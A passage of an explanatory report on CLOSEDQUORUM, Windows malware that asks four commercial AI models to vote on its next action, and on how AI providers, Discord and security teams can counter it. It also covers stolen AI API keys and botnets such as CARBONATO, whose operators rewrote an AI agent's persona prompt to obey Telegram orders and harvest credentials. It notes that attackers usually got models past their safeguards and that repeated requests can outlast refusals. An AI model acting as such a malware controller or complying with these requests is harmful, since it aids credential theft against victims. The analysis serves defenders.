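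Their purpose is the better reason to separate the two. BeyondTrust described a method so that defenders could prepare for it, while CLOSEDQUORUM's developer, who has links to carding forums, built a program for stealing. If "implant" means malware written for crime, Fetterman's claim holds. If it also covers a researcher's demonstration, BeyondTrust may have been first with the idea of using a model as the controller, and CLOSEDQUORUM would be the first known criminal version.

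Another company's collection could also contain an older example. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) analysed 405 samples that involve AI in some way, a far broader group than the nine families Fetterman had counted. Most were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions, and only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's endpoint protection software. But Unit 42 wrote that the samples ranged from malware that only imitates AI brands to "agentic execution loops".

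That phrase could describe a program that repeatedly queries a model for its next action and carries it out. If one of those samples is a Windows implant that works this way, Unit 42 had it before Talos published. Whether Talos was still first would then depend on how much Unit 42 had said about it in August. Nobody appears to have put forward such a sample since.

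## Whether relying on commercial AI services helps attackers or defenders

Other criminals have good reason to copy CLOSEDQUORUM only if its design is harder to stop than an ordinary C2 server. An attacker who runs a server has to pay for it, hide it and replace it when investigators seize it. CLOSEDQUORUM's operator avoids that work because AI companies keep the models' servers running for all their customers.

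Blocking the addresses of those servers is also of little use, and SC Media calls it impractical. A company that doesn't need AI could still block every provider, and the program would then get no votes and take none of the actions on its menu. But a partial block would achieve little. If the company leaves only Google's address open because its staff need Gemini, the program can still act on Gemini's vote alone. Blocking Alibaba's address might not stop the requests to Qwen, since the program may send them through OpenRouter.

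The attacker gives up some control in return for this cover. Unlike a server the attacker runs, an AI provider has its own rules and can close an account without going to court. Fetterman, whom Decipher quotes, listed the resulting weaknesses: refusals, rate limits, malformed answers, predictable tie-breaking, a restricted menu and dependence on commercial APIs.

### What the AI providers can do

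A refusal takes effect immediately, without an investigation by the provider, but CLOSEDQUORUM keeps sending requests. Suppose an operator has a key for only one model, and that model has a 99% chance of refusing each request. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one usable answer is 63%, and one vote for "steal" is enough. Real refusals are probably less random. The program seems to send almost the same request each time, so a model that refuses the first may well refuse the rest.

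In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported that safeguards had given little protection in the cases it studied, because most of the attackers got the models to comply.

Stricter safeguards would also make defenders' work harder. Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the way increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. A model may refuse to explain CLOSEDQUORUM's code to an investigator because the request involves password theft.

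Refusals may be more useful to a provider as a warning than as a way to block requests. An account that sends the same refused request hundreds of times a day, from computers in many places, looks very different from a normal customer's, so the provider can close it instead of relying on the model to refuse every time.

Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given period. These limits matter more as an operator infects more computers, because all the operator's copies of the malware share the same keys. Suppose 1,000 infected computers each request a vote from DeepSeek every five minutes, or 200 requests a minute in total. If the account's limit is 60 a minute, DeepSeek answers three requests in ten and each computer gets a vote from it about every 17 minutes on average, which slows the thefts but doesn't prevent them.

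Malformed answers are harder for anyone to use deliberately. A provider that updates its model could make usable votes more or less common without knowing the malware exists.

Closing an account has a lasting effect, but it removes only one of the four models. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Google in the United States would all have to act to cut off all four. Four companies is still a small number compared with the roughly 2,300 domains that Microsoft and law enforcement agencies acted against to disrupt Lumma. But if Talos is right that each customer would use their own keys, the companies would have to repeat the process for every customer.

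### What Discord and the victim's security team can do

Discord may be better able to interfere with the program than any single AI provider, because the program can consult four models but apparently has only one webhook for sending out what it steals. If Discord removed the webhook, the program might continue to hold votes and collect passwords, but the operator would receive neither the passwords nor the models' decisions. A company whose staff don't need Discord for work could block it with much less disruption than blocking AI services would cause.

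The restricted menu helps the victim's security team because it makes the malware more predictable than an agent that writes its own commands. The models can't invent new actions, so the team knows in advance what to look for. For example, Ankura lists three kinds of entry that the program creates to stay on a computer: Registry Run entries, scheduled tasks and event subscriptions in WMI (Windows Management Instrumentation, a set of tools for managing Windows computers).

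Predictable tie-breaking is the least useful weakness for defenders. It lets researchers work out what the program will do with a given set of votes, but a security team rarely sees the votes. DeepSeek could in theory use its deciding vote to answer "move", which does nothing in the copy Talos examined. Unlike a refusal, that vote would win any tie it was part of. But closing the account is much safer, because "move" would be an instruction to spread in any copy that contained the missing code.

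### Why Talos looks for combinations of behaviour

Fetterman wrote that CLOSEDQUORUM "replaces a dedicated C2 endpoint with a chain of correlated behaviors." Talos therefore advises defenders to look for unusual combinations of actions, including accessing LSASS (the Windows process that handles logins and keeps credentials in memory), injecting code into another process, and creating WMI entries to stay on the computer. Many legitimate programs contact an AI service or Discord, but few contact several such services and also take these actions.

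SC Media also suggests looking for traffic to AI providers from an unfamiliar Windows program, similar requests to several models within a short time, and messages to a Discord webhook from the same program or computer.

In a hypothetical company, computer A runs the accounts department's usual invoicing program, which sends each new invoice to Mistral's model. Computer B runs a program that nobody in the IT department recognises.

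| What the security team sees | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Known invoicing software | Unfamiliar Windows program |
| AI services contacted | Mistral | DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini within a minute |
| Discord webhook | No messages | A message soon after the AI requests |
| Stored credentials | No access | Reads LSASS memory |

If the company blocked Mistral's address, computer A's invoicing would stop working, but the program on computer B could still use DeepSeek and Gemini. An alarm for any contact with an AI service would flag both computers, along with many others in an office that uses AI, while Talos's approach would flag only computer B.

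Each sign on computer B could be innocent by itself. A programmer comparing models might contact all three services, and some security software reads LSASS memory. Suppose 300 of the company's 10,000 computers run something that contacts several AI services, and 200 run something that reads LSASS memory. If the two were unrelated, about six computers would show both signs by chance. Even fewer would have one program doing both. A security team can check six computers much faster than all 300.

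The two signs will sometimes be related, since a security product that uses AI might show both. Neither Decipher nor SC Media gives figures for how often Talos's approach would catch the malware or raise a false alarm.

Waiting for the full combination also delays the response, because the theft has already begun by the time computer B has read LSASS memory. CLOSEDQUORUM sends the models' decision to Discord before acting on it, so the AI requests and the Discord message could give a slightly earlier warning. But a team that acted on those signs alone would have more false alarms.

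Relying on AI services therefore hides the malware's instructions better than the malware itself. Security teams already looked for signs of password theft and code injection before malware used AI models. The panel of models protects CLOSEDQUORUM against outages, but it also gives defenders another sign to look for, because an ordinary password stealer does not need to contact several AI companies within a minute.

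### What the providers and Discord have said and done

SC Media's report, Xakep's article and Ankura's bulletin on CLOSEDQUORUM include no comment from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Google or Discord. None mentions a provider closing an account or Discord removing a webhook because of the malware.

The companies may still have acted. The public copy contains only placeholders, so it would not help an AI provider find an account or Discord find a channel. Development builds might have been more useful to them, but the three reports don't say whether Talos passed on any keys.

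In an earlier case, Google reported disabling the accounts behind PromptFlux. Google was unusually well placed to do this because its own researchers found the malware and its model received the requests. The malware was also still in development, so the case doesn't show how well closing accounts works against an active attack.

OpenAI likewise closed the account behind SesameOp after Microsoft found the backdoor. Neither case shows how quickly a provider would notice such use without outside help. The criminal whose logs TrendAI studied was able to use Gemini for about a month.

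### Stolen keys and the limits of cancelling them

A provider can cancel a stolen key as easily as any other, but a stolen key may be harder to spot because the account belongs to a real customer with a normal payment history. Cancelling the key can also interrupt that customer's service. No public evidence shows that CLOSEDQUORUM has used stolen keys, but other criminals were collecting them in 2026.

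One example is CARBONATO, a botnet that attacks computers running Docker, a popular system for running software in isolated packages called containers. In August 2026, researchers at the security company ThreatDown found an archive of the operators' files on the open internet (*CARBONATO*, 2026). The archive held 4.3 gigabytes of files going back to October 2024, including the botnet's tools and fake cryptocurrency wallet apps.

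CARBONATO breaks into computers whose Docker controls are open to the internet without a password. It then installs Hermes, the free AI agent that an attacker also ran at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The operators left the agent's code unchanged but replaced the file that defines its persona with a 39-line prompt. The prompt tells the agent to follow orders sent through Telegram, stay on the computer and collect credentials.

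According to Xakep, API keys for AI services are among the priority targets of the Carbonato botnet's agent. SC Media's *New Carbonato botnet uses AI framework to target insecure Docker daemons* also mentions the collection of API keys. A person still gives the agent its tasks, so Carbonato depends more on its operators than CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to.

It is less clear what CARBONATO's operators do with the keys. Security Affairs, which published Paganini's *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next* (2026), claimed in a separate headline that the botnet steals credentials "to Fund Its Own LLM Gateway". Stolen keys could give such a gateway access that somebody else pays for. Xakep and SC Media report the theft of keys but not this use of them. Xakep does list a setting called CARBONATO_API_KEY among the botnet's traces. The name would fit a gateway that the operators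 run themselves, but it is weak evidence.

Other attackers have taken keys from a company's gateway. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to route requests to different AI models. The attackers' code searched the running gateway for passwords and other secrets, including keys for AI providers. Since a gateway can hold keys for several providers, a single break-in may expose accounts at all of them.

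Criminals can also buy access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers use fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts to offer subscriptions at 70% to 90% below the normal price. An attacker who loses one account may therefore find a cheap replacement. Not every account would suit CLOSEDQUORUM, though, because a chat subscription doesn't necessarily come with an API key.

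Some stolen data is free. Okta examined a collection that someone had released on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract paying subscribers. It covered 5,871 infected computers and included passwords, API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in without a password. The figure is a count of computers, so it doesn't show how many working AI keys were in the collection.

Cancelling a single key may not be enough if the thief controls the account behind it. Unit 42 found that attackers use stolen corporate developer accounts to create new API keys. Many resellers of cheap AI access rely on such stolen credentials because they couldn't profit if they paid full price. To shut the thief out, the provider or the account's owner has to secure the account as well as cancel the key.

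The owner of a stolen key may notice an unexpected bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* describes malware with a command to run up charges on somebody else's AI account. Qrator Research Labs, which studied the seller's advertisement and documentation, advises companies to cancel exposed keys, compare bills with actual use and set spending limits. These steps would probably work better against x47.c's command than against CLOSEDQUORUM, whose requests for a one-word choice and a short explanation should cost little unless an operator infects many computers.

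x47.c also has a module that uses a model from Elon Musk's company xAI to choose among ready-made ways of staying on a computer and hiding there. Qrator published its findings a day after Talos's post, so they don't disprove Fetterman's claim that CLOSEDQUORUM was the first publicly documented implant of its kind. According to the seller's material, x47.c falls back on local code if it can't reach the model. If that is true, cancelling its keys would remove the AI but leave the malware working. CLOSEDQUORUM can't steal anything without a vote, so cancelling all its keys would stop the thefts until the operator supplied a copy with new ones.
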